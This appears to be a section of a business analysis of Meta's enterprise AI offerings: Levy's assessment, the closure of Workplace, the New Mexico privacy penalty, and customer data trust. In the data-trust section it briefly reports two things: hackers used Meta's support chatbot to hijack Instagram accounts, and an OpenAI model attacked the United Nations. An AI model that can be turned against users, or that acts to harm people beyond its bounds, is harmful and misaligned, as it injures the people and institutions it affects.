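Some of the most quoted doubts about Meta in enterprise AI predate Meta Enterprise Platform. In May, PYMNTS commented on a unit through which Naomi Gleit planned to send teams to customers. Product managers would lead the work, data engineers would prepare the customer's data for Meta's AI, and software engineers would connect Meta's products to the customer's systems. PYMNTS found the approach familiar, since OpenAI and Google Cloud were doing much the same, and thought only the company behind it was unusual.

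Technology analyst Carmi Levy commented in June on Meta Business Agent and the Business Agent Platform in the CIO.com article *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026). He found it somewhat "off-brand" for Meta to pursue the same large-company work as established agent vendors, but thought it couldn't risk missing the trend because its older social networks were maturing and it needed growth to pay for its AI plans.

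Levy expected Meta to do best with small and medium-sized firms, many of which have spent years building an audience on its apps. An agent is easier to sell when it is added to a program they already know. He saw "an uphill battle" with larger clients because they already trusted other vendors and had more complex work.

Parts of Levy's assessment are now out of date. When he made it, Meta hadn't opened its API to the public or released Muse Code or the Muse agent, and Desai was still running MongoDB. A software team can now try Meta's models without giving Meta any role in customer service, and Desai has the kind of experience with large clients that Levy thought the company lacked.

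But Levy's distinction between small and large customers still holds. Zuckerberg plans to sell the Muse agent to small businesses first. Meta could most simply show that Levy was too pessimistic by naming a large company that has signed with the new unit, but it has not yet done so.

### Workplace and Clara Shih

Meta's record in business software is another reason for doubt. In 2016 it launched Workplace, a version of Facebook that companies could use for announcements, groups and chat. In 2024 Meta announced that it would close the product. According to 龙, Workplace lost out to Slack, a workplace chat program now owned by Salesforce.

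A closure like this can be costly for customers. If the 2,000-person retailer had used Workplace, it would have had to choose a replacement, move its groups and documents, and train its employees on the new program. One hour of training per employee at $30 an hour would cost $60,000, not counting the IT department's work. The retailer's IT managers would probably remember this when Meta tried to sell them AI.

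Workplace also shows that being familiar can do little to help a product against strong competitors. Most employees already knew how to use Facebook, so they needed little training in Workplace. Meta now makes a similar argument about WhatsApp, though the comparison isn't perfect. An employer can choose the program its employees use to chat, but a shop in Brazil has to answer customers in WhatsApp because they already use it and the shop can't easily move them to Slack.

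龙 also counts Shih's departure as part of Meta's mixed record. She left for personal reasons, but customers need continuity, and Desai is the third executive to lead such an effort in under two years.

Workplace depended on employers to survive, but Meta needs the Muse models for its own apps and would keep developing them even if few companies bought them. Developers can also switch away from the Muse API fairly easily, so its closure would be only a nuisance.

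The risk is greater for agents that use a company's own systems. Over a year, the retailer might write dozens of instructions for Meta Business Agent, connect it to three or four systems and set limits on refunds. It would have to redo much of that work if it switched to another vendor. Meta could also keep its models but drop the features that only companies need, such as central records of what agents have done.

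Meta moves money away from major projects when its priorities change. In 2021 it renamed itself to reflect its ambitions in virtual worlds. In October 2026 it said it would shift investment from Reality Labs, the division behind those ambitions, to help fund AI. Shareholders may welcome that flexibility, but a business customer has reason to ask for several years of guaranteed support and a long notice period. Meta could offer both in a contract without improving its technology.

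### The New Mexico penalty

Companies must also decide whether to let Meta handle confidential data. In October, a court decision about how Facebook had treated its users gave them a new reason to hesitate.

The case goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm used the data to build psychological profiles of voters for targeted advertising, including in the 2016 presidential election. A whistleblower revealed this in 2018. New Mexico sued over what Facebook had told consumers about its use of data and its efforts against misinformation and hate speech.

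In September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Facebook had misled people in New Mexico more than 43 million times. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, or $219.5 billion in total. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. According to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026), the state had asked for $35–40 billion, while Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion.

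Meta plans to appeal. Vanian (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*, quotes its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, as "confident" that it will win. The penalty could therefore fall or disappear, but it could also grow, because the judge set interest at 15% a year until Meta pays. At a 60% margin, Meta would need $6.25 billion of enterprise revenue a year to cover the $3.75 billion in annual interest.

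The case concerned statements to consumers between 2010 and 2021, before any of the Muse products existed. It doesn't show that Meta has misused a business customer's data. A large company also has protections that a Facebook user lacked, since it can negotiate what Meta may do with its data, demand an outside audit and sue for breach of contract.

But the jury's findings are relevant because they concern what Facebook told people about their data, and companies now have to rely on what Meta tells them. For example, Meta says its employees may not look inside the Muse agent's Secure VM, although they technically could. Mathew also cited the involvement of Facebook's senior leadership in the violations, and Smalley names Zuckerberg as one of the executives concerned. Zuckerberg still runs Meta, and Desai reports to him, so a customer can't blame the problem entirely on managers who have left.

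### Whether companies will trust Meta with their data

The New Mexico case was about Meta's honesty, but Levy had already questioned in June whether outsiders could trick its agents. He mentioned Meta's "checkered AI security track record" after hackers used its support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, and doubted that such a record would win over the people who approve software in large companies.

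Better engineering can reduce the first risk. Since Levy spoke, Meta has added several safeguards to the Muse agent and offered to pay researchers who defeat them. Companies can also test an agent before they connect it to anything important. They can't test in the same way whether a vendor will keep a promise about data on its servers, so they have to rely on contracts, audits and technical barriers such as the planned Confidential VM.

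Meta's data is also part of its sales pitch. In June a spokesperson told CIO.com that the context from existing conversations "becomes intelligence for the agent", which can use it to send personalised marketing messages and follow up on orders. VKTR had similarly written in an earlier article on Shih's unit that Meta's knowledge of its users could help a business predict what customers want, as long as Meta used the data ethically and securely.

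A retailer might like its agent to know that a customer has been looking for a white raincoat, but it wouldn't want its own customers' questions to help a competitor sell raincoats. Before signing, it should get a written answer on whether Meta uses one company's conversations to improve another company's agent or its ads.

Buyers will also compare Meta with its competitors, some of which have serious problems of their own. On the day Meta launched its platform, OpenAI was in the news because one of its models had attacked the United Nations. Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, but companies still let it handle their email. If no vendor has a spotless record, Meta may only need to offer protections as good as the others'.

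The amount of trust required depends on the product, so a company could reasonably buy a search box like the retailer's and refuse the Muse agent. The search box sends Meta a shopper's words and some product descriptions already public on the retailer's website. Meta Business Agent might also need names, addresses and orders, but the conversation already takes place on a Meta app. The Muse agent would need employees' email, which can include salaries, legal advice and confidential plans.

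Small businesses may accept Meta's terms more readily because they already depend on its apps. But a bakery can't negotiate its own contract or pay for an audit, and its owner probably won't read the terms closely. Of all Meta's possible business customers, small-business owners are in the position most like that of the Facebook users in New Mexico.
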